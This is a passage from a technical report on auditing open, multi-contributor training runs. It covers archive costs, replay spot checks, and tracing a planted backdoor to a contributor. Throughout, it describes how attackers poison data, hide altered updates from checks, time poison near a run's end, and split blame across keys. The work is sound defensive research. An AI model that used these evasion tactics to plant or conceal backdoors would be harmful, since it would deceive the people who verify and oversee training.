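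The organizer could instead have everyone reset the optimizer at the start of each round. A replay would then need only the shared weights, data and settings, not any private optimizer state. But AdamW would have to rebuild its averages from the first few gradients of every round, which could make training worse. How long this takes depends on how quickly the averages decay. If an average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, gradients from before the round have less than 1% of the weight after 100 steps. If it keeps 99.9%, they still have about 90% of the weight, so a reset would discard much more information.

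The third choice is to save the states occasionally and recompute the rest. Saving them every ten rounds cuts storage from 2,400 TB to 240 TB. Suppose the archive has contributor 17's state from the start of round 411. To check round 420, the verifier repeats all ten rounds from 411 to 420, which costs about $25 at the assumed GPU price. Each of these rounds begins from the known shared weights, so if the replay is inexact, only the optimizer's averages carry errors from one round to the next.

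Recomputation requires the data from every round in between. If contributor 17 deletes the batches of round 411, nobody can exactly replay any round from 411 to 420. A contributor with something to hide in one round could therefore destroy the evidence by deleting harmless-looking data from an earlier round.

### Keeping hashes and recomputing the rest

When replay is exact, an organizer can store hashes instead of checkpoints, along with the initial weights, the data and the settings. An investigator who needs a checkpoint recomputes it and compares its hash with the logged one. For inexact replays, Jia and colleagues considered hash methods that give similar results for similar weights, but found it difficult to choose a limit on acceptable differences that would suit every run length and checkpoint interval.

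A hash can confirm that a recovered file is the original, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. In an averaged run there is one lucky exception. If the archive has the shared weights before and after a round and all but one of the updates, the missing update of contributor $j$ is

$$\Delta_{t,j} = K\,(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) - \sum_{k \ne j} \Delta_{t,k}$$

apart from rounding errors, which the factor $K = 30$ enlarges. If two updates are missing, the investigator can recover only their sum. Two colluding contributors who delete their files can therefore prevent anyone from separating their updates.

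Recomputation also requires working software and suitable GPUs. A developer who relies on identical chips may be unable to rent them in ten years. The hashes would still be valid, but a mismatch could then come from the new hardware.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reduces the dependence on one type of chip by storing rounding decisions, packed five to a byte. For GPT-2, these take about 39 KB per token. At that rate, the invented run's 900 billion tokens would need about 35,000 TB, and the real total would be higher because its model is larger than GPT-2. The rounding log also contains no weights, so an investigator who has lost the training data cannot use it to reconstruct anything.

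### Keeping only the segments drawn for checking

SciCheck, the system that Nguyen and colleagues designed for scientists who verify each other's models, deletes most checkpoints during the run:

1. The scientist publishes the dataset, the architecture and the settings before training.
2. During training, the scientist saves the weights, optimizer state and batch order for each segment of 50 steps.
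3. After each epoch, the scientist publishes one Merkle root that commits to all of that epoch's segments.
4. A random number that did not exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, selects segments for checking.
5. The scientist keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest.

The verifier replays ten segments per run and divides each error by the distance the weights moved. For networks with about 300,000 weights, committing one epoch at a time reduced peak checkpoint storage from 2,312 MB to 140 MB in one case and from 292 MB to 60 MB in another. Across all sizes tested, it used 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint.

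Checking a random sample of segments is enough to catch someone who skips a large part of the training. If a scientist fabricates a share $s$ of the segments, the chance of passing $n$ random checks is at most about $(1-s)^n$. For ten checks and 10% fabrication, that limit is 35%. In tests, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed, and none passed when scientists fabricated half the run. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 checks would catch 95% of runs with 10% fabrication.

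Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a scientist who tampers with a single segment to plant a backdoor. In their runs, the draw would include that segment with a probability of only 1.5% to 12%. Otherwise, the scientist deletes the evidence as the protocol instructs, and an investigator who later learns which segment to examine will find only its hash. SciCheck is therefore a good way to save space when checking for skipped work, but a poor archive for investigating a planted behavior.

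The draws must also stay unpredictable to the end. If the verifier reveals ten draws one epoch at a time, the scientist knows after the tenth that nobody will check the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing each segment independently, so that the scientist can't predict later draws from earlier ones. They have not yet implemented the published commitments, and their largest models had about 500,000 weights.

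In the hypothetical run, each selected segment would consist of a 120 GB starting state and 40 GB of final weights. Keeping one per contributor and round would take 4,800 TB, more than everything in the earlier table. Keeping segments for a random 1% of the 30,000 entries would take 48 TB.

SciCheck also records a few statistics at every step, such as the loss and the length of the gradient. For the hypothetical run, these statistics would take up less than 1 GB, but they are weak evidence because the scientist supplies them. When scientists filled the gaps in fabricated runs with slightly altered statistics from genuine training, every statistical detector tested did little better than guessing.

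### Who stores the log, and for how long

The organizer can save the most money by making contributors store their own batches, updates and optimizer states. It then keeps only hashes and requests the files when a question arises. This works for checks during the run, because a contributor who cannot produce a file loses pay. Years later that penalty no longer applies, and a guilty contributor has a strong incentive to claim that the files were lost. Without the file, the organizer can use the hash to prove that it once existed, but not to show what it contained.

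Copies held by other people solve this problem. A single hard disk can hold 3 TB of compressed updates, so every contributor could keep the complete set. When a run already compresses its updates this heavily, there is little reason to discard any.

Cloud archives charge every month, and the trainers in an open run may be volunteers, whereas Srivastava and colleagues describe storage as a one-time cost to a trainer who is probably a large commercial provider. The organizer of an open run could cover storage by setting aside part of the contributors' pay. Ten years of archive storage for the uncompressed updates would cost about $40,000 at current prices, or $1,340 for each of 30 contributors. Later investigators could pay for their own downloads, since AWS lets an archive's owner charge transfer fees to whoever requests the data.

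No fixed retention period is certain to be long enough. A backdoor can go unnoticed for years, and people may still use derived models long after the organizer stops distributing the original. The sensible period therefore differs by file. Hashes and signed entries cost so little to store that the organizer can keep them indefinitely. Keeping compressed updates for ten years costs about $400. Keeping optimizer states after the routine checks is much harder to justify, especially if the organizer can recompute them.

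The archive also needs occasional checks for damaged files. AWS charges $0.004 per gigabyte to recompute checksums, or about $1,100 for 300 TB.

### Privacy and copyright

If a verifier may ask for private batches at any time, the prover must keep the private dataset for as long as the log is supposed to be useful. This conflicts with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which generally bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than they need it and lets people ask for their data to be erased. The regulation has exceptions, such as for legal claims, but the mere possibility of a future investigation may not qualify.

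A Merkle tree still works after such a deletion. If the organizer erases a document and the random number mixed into its hash, the remaining hash reveals nothing about the text and still connects the other documents to the published root. But the batch that contained the document is now incomplete, so an exact replay of that step will fail, as will replays of later steps in the round unless someone saved a checkpoint in between. A replay with a tolerance may still pass, because one document among 300,000 tokens usually changes the update very little. It may also pass if a contributor falsely claimed that the missing document was harmless.

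Copyright can limit the archive even if the training was legal. The European Union's exception for text and data mining lets developers keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, and it is unclear whether that covers keeping them for an audit years later. A developer could instead store each document's web address and hash, then download the text again when needed. The hash would show whether the text had changed, but the developer could not reconstruct the original batch from a changed page.

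Erasing the documents may not be enough, because updates can also reveal private training data. Archiving individual updates removes the protection that secure aggregation would have given contributors, so the organizer has to choose between their privacy and a record of who changed the model and how.

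## Whether checking the log would catch a planted behavior

A verifier with a complete archive can replay any entry in an open run's log. Whether the replay exposes a planted behavior depends on how the behavior was planted.

### Three routes into the model

Suppose a contributor wants to plant a backdoor in the finished model. They could declare clean batches in the log but secretly add poisoned documents when they train. A replay uses only the declared documents, so it ends at different weights, and the verifier will notice the difference if the tolerance is tight enough.

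If the run lets contributors supply their own data, contributor 17 can instead declare the poisoned documents and train on them as instructed. Replays and cryptographic proofs then succeed, because the computation was correct. An organizer who assigns all the data prevents this, because any poisoned document a contributor adds is then undeclared.

The harmful documents may also be in the shared corpus before the run begins. Every contributor can then be honest and pass every replay. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in any of them. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

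Replay therefore helps only against undeclared training. Even then, someone has to replay the right entries.

### The chance of hitting an altered update

Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ entries in a log are altered, and the organizer replays $n$ entries chosen at random after the contributors have committed to them. The chance of replaying at least one altered entry is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}.$$

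The invented run has 30,000 entries. If ten are altered and the organizer replays 1% of the log, the organizer has a 99% chance of missing each altered entry. The chance of missing all ten is about $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%, which leaves only a 9.6% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, the organizer would have to replay about 26% of the log.

| Altered entries | Chance of finding at least one by replaying 1% | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
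|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

At the prices assumed for the archive, replaying 1% of the run costs about $750 and replaying 26% costs about $19,500.

A careful attacker could plausibly spread 250 poisoned documents over ten log entries, or 25 per entry. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Each of the ten entries covers 30 million tokens, of which 0.14% would be poisoned. However, Souly and colleagues did not test runs that average updates from many contributors, where an attacker might need more poisoned documents.

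The organizer can sometimes improve the odds of replaying an altered interval with the same amount of computation. If contributors save a checkpoint every ten steps, the organizer can replay one random ten-step interval in each of 3,000 entries instead of 300 whole entries. If the attacker altered every interval of the ten entries, this raises the chance of replaying at least one altered interval from 9.6% to 65%. An attacker who expects this can put all the poison for each entry into one interval, which brings the chance back to 9.6%.

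Replaying an altered entry may also fail to detect the change, because a replay with a loose tolerance may miss a few poisoned documents. If a replay detects an altered entry with probability $d$, the chance of catching the attacker falls to about $1 - (1 - dn/N)^k$. Exact replay avoids this problem.

### What penalties change

A contributor who takes part in every round has 1,000 entries in the log. If a spot check catches one altered entry, the organizer can replay the other 999 for about $2,500, find the remaining altered entries and restart the run from a checkpoint saved before the first of them. An attacker with one key therefore has to get every altered update past the checks. If 1% of updates are checked, an attack that needs ten altered updates would succeed 90% of the time, while one that needs an altered update in 300 different rounds would succeed only 5% of the time.

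The attacker can use ten keys with one altered update each, so that catching one update exposes only one key. The organizer could respond to the first detection by checking every contributor more often, as long as the files from earlier rounds still exist.

Deposits add a financial loss. In the formula from *OVIG*, the deposit needed to deter an attacker depends on the chance of catching them over the whole attack, so an attack that requires repeated cheating is easier to deter. For a manipulation worth $1 million and a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing an honest contributor, ten altered updates would require these deposits, ignoring pay and saved computing costs:

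| Share of entries replayed | Chance of catching the attacker | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | $10 million |
| 5% | 40% | $1.5 million |
| 26% | 95% | $53,000 |

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each honest replay has a 0.5% chance of failing, an honest contributor with 1,000 entries has a 5% chance of failing at least once when the organizer checks 1% of the log, and a 73% chance when the organizer checks 26%. The organizer would have to confirm each failure with further replays before taking anyone's deposit.

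### Three checks tested against attackers

Most replay schemes were designed to catch skipped work, but researchers have tested three against attackers who tried to change a model's behavior. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes RTTD, which has several servers repeat the same training and compares the results. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, which repeats single steps but recomputes only the last layers of the model. *OVIG* compares gradients after a replay.

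| | RTTD | Proof-of-Training-Steps | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Image classifiers and BERT | Four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights | Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion |
| Attack | Eight kinds of image backdoor and two kinds of text backdoor | Backdoors that cause refusals or harmful answers | Altered inputs, skipped work, and gradients steered toward chosen answers |
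| Poisoning rate | As much as the attacker liked | 10% to 75% of a batch | No poisoned share; the attacker altered inputs or gradients directly |
| Detection | 239 of 240 servers classified correctly in the main test | From 10% poisoning in three models, but only from 50% in the fourth when checking the last layer alone | Every altered interval that the committee replayed |
| Did the attacker know of the check? | In some tests | The attacker hid extra steps but did not adapt the update to the check | In the steering test |

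### Comparing several servers

RTTD compares how the servers' models behave, so honest servers don't have to return the same weights. It uses a measure called Zest, which hides parts of test images, records how each model's answers change, and computes the distance between any two models' patterns of change. Honest servers start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data, so their models behave alike even with different random seeds. A server that also teaches its model a backdoor returns one that behaves differently from the honest ones.

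In the main experiments, eight honest and eight malicious servers each trained an image classifier, typically for five epochs. Over 15 such runs, RTTD caught all 120 malicious servers and misclassified one of the 120 honest ones. In a smaller test with BERT, it classified all five servers correctly. It also did not flag honest servers that had received an already backdoored model. This is useful in an open run, but it means agreement among the servers does not show that their starting model was clean.

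Jia and colleagues then gave the attackers full knowledge of the method and unlimited computation. The attackers trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean model on partly hidden images, in some tests the same images that Zest used. The backdoored models still did not match the clean model closely enough to pass as honestly trained. When RTTD compared weights instead of behavior, attackers could avoid detection by lowering their learning rate.

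This is good evidence for image classifiers, but the method would be hard to use in an open run. RTTD needed about six honest servers to be right more than 95% of the time. To check one of contributor 17's entries, the organizer would need six other honest contributors to repeat it, so checking 1% of the log would add 6% to the run's total computation. RTTD also assumes that malicious servers do not collude, although it still worked when five of 15 servers returned the same backdoored model. Zest works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models that generate text.

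RTTD also would not catch a contributor who openly supplied harmful data, because the other servers would train on the same data and learn the same backdoor.

### Checking only the last layers

Proof-of-Training-Steps saves computation by having the auditor recompute only the last layer's update. Training computes gradients from the last layer backward, so the auditor can stop after that layer, which made checking up to three times as fast as training. The auditor then measures the distance between this update and the trainer's, and rejects the step if the distance is larger than randomness in honest training would explain.

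Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned the models for one step on batches with various shares of poisoned examples. When 10% of the examples were poisoned to plant a refusal backdoor, Llama-3.2-1B refused 56% of prompts with the trigger and 8% of prompts without it. With 75% poisoned, it refused 89% with the trigger and 80% without. An ordinary test would catch the second model immediately, so detecting heavy poisoning is not very useful. The check matters most at 10%, where recomputing only the last layer was not enough to show the difference for Llama, but recomputing a few more layers was.

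Trainers who secretly ran up to three extra poisoned steps were easier to catch, because their weights ended more than three times as far from the auditor's. But the attackers in these tests trained the whole model on the poisoned batch. An attacker who knows that the auditor compares only the last layers could update those layers honestly and use poisoned data for the earlier ones, so that every compared weight would match. To stop this, the auditor would have to recompute all the layers at least some of the time, without announcing when.

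The method also assumes that the trainer and the auditor use identical hardware, and it became less reliable when more than one step passed between checks. Contributor 17's entry covers 100 steps, and saving the weights and optimizer state after every step would take 12 TB for this entry alone.

### Steering a model within the tolerance

*OVIG* tested its gradient check on logs of 1,000 intervals each, 200 of them altered. Some alterations were small, such as changing one token in a language model's input. The check rejected every altered interval and accepted every unaltered one.

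*OVIG* also tested an attacker who knew the rule and stayed just within its limits. At each step, the attacker added a second gradient to the normal one to steer the model toward a wrong answer on a chosen input, one where the model was already close to giving another answer. Without any check, 100 steps of this changed the answer in 86% of cases for Qwen3-4B and in every case for the two classifiers. When the attacker had to stay within *OVIG*'s limits, none of the attacks succeeded.

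For Qwen3-4B, the average push toward the wrong answer fell from 0.618 to 0.0000034, measured in the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Even if the push grew in proportion to the number of steps, it would reach only about 0.03 in a run of a million steps. This is encouraging, but the attack changed the answers to particular inputs and did not install a trigger, and a backdoor might need a different kind of change.

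Ordinary tests would have missed the planted behavior. In a separate experiment without the log check, attackers changed all ten of the answers they targeted in a ResNet-152 classifier, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

The same attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 64% of the time against RTTD and 86% of the time against the memorization test by Choi and colleagues, who say their test misses small additions of data. These comparisons are less informative than they look because *OVIG* used its own simplified versions of both methods. It also applied RTTD to a language model, although RTTD's creators had said the method lacked a suitable measure for such models.

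### When honest training removes a backdoor

A neural network tends to lose behaviors that its training no longer reinforces. Honest batches do not contain the trigger, so they don't reinforce the backdoor, and each honest step may weaken it a little. Seddik and colleagues (2026) call this weakening "absorption" and combine it with rare checks.

In their model of trainers who take turns, an attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to install the backdoor, which then survives at most $\pi$ consecutive honest steps. Let $q$ be the chance that a step is honest. In the case most favorable to the attacker, honest steps do not undo a half-finished attack, and the formula for the long-run chance that the backdoor is active simplifies to

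$$P = 1 - q^{\pi+1}.$$

Absorption works only if attackers rarely control a training step, because the backdoor is active unless the last $\pi + 1$ steps were all honest. In experiments with an image classifier, $\pi$ was 27. At that value, the backdoor is active 95% of the time if 90% of the steps are honest, and about 25% of the time even if 99% are honest.

The checks are meant to make those turns rare. The owner verifies a random 10% of the steps, rejects any malicious update it detects, and lowers the trainer's weight in the draw for later turns by 20%. Seddik and colleagues simulated 100 trainers, half of whom were malicious and put a small pixel pattern on 30% of the images in their batches. After 10,000 steps, the backdoor worked on 99.5% of triggered images with absorption alone and on 7.2% with the checks. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 80%, and the checks added about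 3% to the computing time.

Seddik and colleagues simulated the verification itself, assuming it would recognize 90% of the malicious steps it examined, a figure they took from their work on Proof-of-Training-Steps. An attacker who can avoid that check would also avoid the penalties.

The reported drop also seems too fast for the published rule, under which each catch reduces only the caught trainer's weight. With 50 malicious trainers and these settings, their combined share of the turns would fall from 50% to only about 23% after 10,000 steps, and by the formula the backdoor would still be active almost all the time. The result would make more sense if the simulation penalized all the malicious trainers for each catch, but a real owner could do this only after working out which trainers were acting together. The proof that the attack eventually fails applies to an endless run, so it does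 not show how long the defense takes to work.

The defense also assumes that the attacker does not know when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait until the last few steps to add the poison, when too few honest steps remain to remove it. Open runs often announce their length, and a planned decline in the learning rate can also show how close the end is. The organizer can check the end of the run more thoroughly. In the invented run, replaying every entry of the last 50 rounds would cost about $3,750.

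Backdoors may last much longer in language models. Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor into the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia that made it switch from English to German, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier batches. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. An organizer therefore can't assume that a fixed number of clean steps will remove every backdoor.

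In a run that averages updates, honest and malicious contributors train at the same time, so the formula for trainers who take turns does not apply. If one of the 30 contributors poisons every round, the model never trains on honest updates alone, although the other 29 updates dilute the poison.

### Looking for the backdoor itself

If a contributor openly supplies poisoned data, the update passes replay and the contributor receives no penalty. The organizer has to examine the data or the update for signs of harm.

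*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system for examining updates when participants train by exchanging models directly with their neighbors. Each participant searches every model it receives for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different images to the same class. This search often raises false alarms, because an honest participant whose images are mostly of cats will also push the model toward answering "cat". The recipient therefore asks the sender's other neighbors what they found. Neighbors find similar patterns when the trigger is real, whereas the patterns from a false alarm look random and differ from one neighbor to the next.

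ARGUS reduced the success rate of backdoors from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within five percentage points of an ideal defense that knew who the attackers were. In its threat model, attackers can know the algorithm and cooperate, but each participant must have enough honest neighbors. Biswas and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, mostly with triggers that covered a small patch of the image. A trigger for a language model can be any phrase, so there are far more possibilities to search.

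Searching for triggers can also fail against an attacker who prepares for it. Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs triggers from a finished image classifier, missed about half of the backdoors that Jia and colleagues trained at one hundredth of the normal learning rate.

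## Tracing a planted behavior to a contributor

Suppose that, months after the invented run's model is released, a user notices that a certain phrase in a prompt makes the model write code that installs a password-stealing software package. The archive contains every update, optimizer state, batch and signed entry. The organizer wants to know who planted the behavior.

| Step | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
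|---|---|---|
| From the behavior to log entries | Scores that single out certain updates, then a retraining run without them | Several contributors may each have planted enough to produce the behavior |
| From the entries to a key | Valid signatures over the updates and data hashes | The signature covers the update but not the data |
| From the key to a person | Records from outside the log, such as payments, accounts and login times | Someone stole, bought or shared the key |
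| From the person to an intent | Signs that the person knew the data or update was harmful | The contributor trained in good faith on text that someone else had poisoned |

Checking the signatures takes almost no work. Most of the research concerns the first step, and the log is little help with the last two.

### Retraining without a suspect

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect's updates and see whether the phrase still works. To remove contributor $j$ from round $s$ onward, the investigator starts from the logged weights of that round and runs

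$$\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t + \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \Delta'_{t,k}$$

where the primes mark the weights and updates of the new run. In round $s$ itself, the other 29 logged updates are still usable, because those contributors started from the same shared weights. In every later round they would have started from different weights, so the investigator has to compute their updates again from the logged batches.

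At the prices assumed for the archive, each update costs $2.50 to compute. Removing contributor 17 from the whole run costs about $72,500, nearly as much as the original training, and testing all 30 contributors this way would cost about $2.2 million. Removing only the update from round 412 still costs $44,100, because 588 rounds follow it.

The new run soon drifts from the old one because a change in the shared weights alters every later gradient, as rounding errors did in the ResNet-20 replays. The distance between the two final models therefore doesn't measure what the suspect did, and the investigator has to compare the models' behavior instead.

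Drift can also strengthen or weaken a backdoor by chance. Suppose the phrase works on 90% of prompts in the released model and on 5% after retraining without contributor 17. The drop is convincing evidence against contributor 17 only if the rate stays near 90% when the investigator retrains without an innocent contributor instead. Three runs without contributor 17 and three control runs would cost $435,000.

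If there is only one attacker, the investigator can save money by removing contributors in groups. The first run leaves out 15 of the 30. If the behavior disappears, the attacker is among those 15, and the next run leaves out about half of them. Five runs are enough to find the attacker and cost up to $300,000 in total, without controls. This search fails if two attackers each planted enough poison to cause the behavior alone, because the behavior survives whenever one of them remains.

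A shortcut that takes much less compute is to subtract the suspect's logged updates from the final weights. Thudi and colleagues describe a method, Amnesiac Machine Learning, that does this for individual training examples. Subtraction doesn't remove the suspect's effect on later updates, so the result is poor evidence of what the suspect caused.

### Influence tracing

Influence tracing avoids retraining by examining the log of the original run. The investigator writes an example of the behavior, here a prompt containing the phrase followed by the harmful code, and calculates how much each logged update lowered the model's loss on it. A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce the harmful code.

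Call this loss $L_b$. For a small change in the weights, the change in the loss is approximately the gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

$$L_b(\theta_{t+1}) - L_b(\theta_t) \approx \nabla L_b(\theta_t) \cdot \sum_{k} w_{t,k}\,\Delta_{t,k}$$

where $w_{t,k}$ is the weight of contributor $k$ in the average. The right-hand side is a sum with one term per contributor, so each contributor's influence over the whole run is

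$$I_k = \sum_{t} w_{t,k}\,\nabla L_b(\theta_t) \cdot \Delta_{t,k}.$$

A negative total means that the contributor strengthened the behavior. For example, take a model with two weights and a round with three contributors, whose updates count equally. If the gradient of the behavior's loss is (2, −1), the scores are:

| Contributor | Update | Product with the gradient | Share of the change in loss |
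|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.067 |
| B | (−0.3, 0.6) | −1.2 | −0.400 |
| C | (0.1, 0.1) | +0.1 | +0.033 |
| Total | | | −0.433 |

B accounts for −0.40 of a total change of −0.43. Averaging only A and C would have given a change of −0.05.

If B registers four keys and submits the same update under each with a quarter of B's weight, each key scores −0.10, compared with −0.067 for the innocent A. Among 30 contributors with noisy scores, none of the four would stand out, although together they still account for −0.40. The investigator could expose them by dividing each score by the key's weight, which gives −1.2 for each of B's keys and −0.2 for A. B can weaken this check by diluting the poison with honest training under every key.

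Some methods score only an update's direction and ignore its length, which can change who appears most responsible. In the example, A's update points slightly more directly toward the behavior than B's (a cosine of 0.89 compared with 0.80), so these methods would rank A first even though B contributed six times as much to the behavior. To measure what each contributor caused, the investigator has to use the updates as they entered the average, after any scaling by the organizer.

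Computing the gradient for a 1,000-token example in all 1,000 rounds would take only about two and a half minutes on the GPU assumed earlier. The main burden is reading the 300 TB of updates.

The method comes from TracIn, which *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced to measure the influence of single training examples. In its ideal form, TracIn follows the loss through every step, and the model trains on one example at a time without momentum. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls these assumptions unrealistic. An open run's log avoids part of the problem because it holds each contributor's update separately, so the investigator doesn't have to divide up a batch.

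Momentum needs a correction, because an update then keeps moving the model after its own round. If the organizer carries over a fraction $\mu$ of each round's movement to the next, the investigator should multiply an update from round $s$ by

$$\sum_{t \ge s} \mu^{\,t-s}\,\nabla L_b(\theta_t)$$

instead of by the gradient of round $s$ alone. With $\mu = 0.9$, only about a tenth of the movement that an update causes takes place in its own round.

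*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the practical version of TracIn uses only selected checkpoints, which may make its estimates less accurate. The formula also assumes small changes, but each update in the invented run comes from 100 training steps. The investigator can check the approximation by measuring the loss before and after each round. If the loss fell by 0.2 but the scores add up to 0.43, the approximation is poor and the scores for that round are not very reliable.

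Even accurate influence scores don't prove that an update was necessary for the backdoor. An early update may score highly even if honest training later erased the backdoor and another contributor planted it again. Influence tracing is better suited to choosing suspects, whom the investigator can then test by retraining without their updates. If contributor 17's suspicious updates began in round 900, for instance, retraining from that round without them would cost only about $7,250.

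### Tests on classifiers

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, built the first system for tracing a misclassified input back to poisoned training data. It works by clearing innocent examples:

1. For every training example, the system computes a gradient that estimates how the model would change if it had not learned from that example.
2. It divides the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
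3. It makes the model "unlearn" one cluster by fine-tuning it to give no clear answer on those examples, while keeping its performance on the rest.
4. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, the cluster is innocent and the system sets it aside.
5. It divides the remaining examples again, until it can clear no more of them.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the original model's loss on the attacker's input was 0.09. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91.

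Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, 98.4% to 99.8% of the examples the system flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found 96.8% to 99.9% of all poisoned examples (recall). Processing the largest dataset, which had 2.6 million images, took three and a half hours on one GPU. The influence function, an older method that requires second derivatives, stayed below 69% on both measures for CIFAR-10 and had not finished on the larger ImageNet dataset after 15 days on four GPUs.

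Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole method. These attackers disguised their poison as ordinary data, added harmless examples to confuse the clustering, or split the poison into two groups. These tactics mostly weakened the attack. In one face recognition test, 10,000 added examples lowered the precision from 99.8% to 94.1% but also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

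This is strong evidence for classifiers whose data an attacker has poisoned. It applies less well to open runs, because Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker can change only the data. A contributor to an open run submits the update itself and may have altered it directly. The tracing system would then find no poisoned examples, although replaying the entry could expose the alteration.

### Tests that name contributors

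In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) apply influence tracing to runs in which contributors send updates to a server. Their system, FLForensics, addresses a weakness of the basic score. An honest contributor may also have made the harmful answer more likely, by training on a lot of code that used the package from the opening example before anyone knew it was harmful.

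FLForensics therefore computes a second score for an input without the trigger, paired with the same wrong answer. For a language model, this could be the same prompt without the phrase. With the signs reversed so that a higher score means more influence, invented results might be:

| Contributor | Score with the trigger | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted the backdoor | 40 | 3 |
| Honest, with much code that uses the package | 25 | 24 |
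| Honest, with other text | 4 | 4 |

Only the saboteur trained the model to react to the phrase. FLForensics groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and flags as malicious the groups whose second score is low compared with the first.

The experiments used five small datasets, three kinds of attack and 100 contributors, or 40 for the largest images. In the main tests, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of contributors correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest contributors as attackers and missed at most 12.5% of the attackers. With the first score alone, it often flagged 10% or more of the honest contributors.

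At a false accusation rate of 3.8%, a run with one attacker and 29 honest contributors would produce about one false accusation on average. The list of suspects would then contain as many innocent people as guilty ones.

Yuqi Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who varied their methods. When attackers poisoned each round with a probability of 20%, FLForensics missed 35% of them, but their backdoor worked on only 20% of inputs. A tiny trigger made FLForensics miss every attacker and wrongly flag 12.5% of honest contributors, but that backdoor had almost no effect. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between succeeding and staying hidden.

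The false accusations in the last case result from how FLForensics sets its threshold. It compares each suspicious group with the average of all suspicious groups, and at least one group is always at or below the average. So if any group has a positive average score, FLForensics flags somebody as an attacker, even if no attack worked. Yuqi Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores differ enough to indicate a trigger, and an investigator should treat that check as essential.

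One test of evasion may also have favored the defense. By default, the server saved updates every ten rounds, while the attacks came every round or every second, fifth or tenth round. If the two schedules started together, every saved round included an attack. An attacker who knew the saving schedule could behave honestly in those rounds. A complete log prevents this, which is a good reason to archive all the compressed updates.

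In one CIFAR-10 test, FLForensics missed two of the 20 attackers, but retraining without the contributors it had identified still reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%.

Another approach looks for changes in a contributor's updates from round to round. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses these changes to estimate when an attack began and which part of an update carries it. The paper reports that most earlier detection methods raise many false alarms, particularly when contributors have different kinds of data. A contributor who poisons every round from the start would probably be harder to find this way, because there would be no honest updates to compare against.

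### Tests on language models

Influence methods have had mixed results with language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which contained a trigger and a response with altered sentiment. Methods that compare the gradients of examples did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar. The paper's method, RepT, uses the model's internal representations of the text and ranked nearly all the poisoned examples first.

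The choice of what to measure also matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports a backdoor test in which the same gradient method scored 0.095, no better than chance, when it traced the loss on the whole response, and 0.296 when it traced how far the chosen answer was ahead of the alternatives. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one scored 0.105. Even with the better measure, only about a third of the examples ranked in the top 5% were poisoned.

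In the harmful-package scenario, the loss on a long piece of code would mostly reflect ordinary programming, so the investigator should measure only the few tokens that name the package. The investigator should choose those tokens before looking at any contributor's score. An investigator who chose them afterward could try different measures until one pointed to a favored suspect.

| Method | What it identifies | Largest reported setting | Result | Tested against attackers who expected it? |
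|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Training examples | Classifier with 2.6 million images | Precision of at least 98.4%, recall of at least 96.8% | Yes, with full knowledge of the method |
| FLForensics | Contributors | 100 contributors, small classifiers | 95–100% classified correctly in the main tests | Yes, but not against avoidance of the saved rounds |
| RepT | Fine-tuning examples | 5,000 examples, three language models | Nearly perfect ranking | No, standard backdoor |
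| Gradient similarity in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* | Fine-tuning examples | One backdoor test on a language model | From chance level to 0.296 | Not established |

None of these tests involved a large language model that many contributors trained from scratch. In such a run, a score from any of these methods would therefore be a reason to investigate a contributor, but weak evidence of guilt by itself.

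### When nobody knows the trigger

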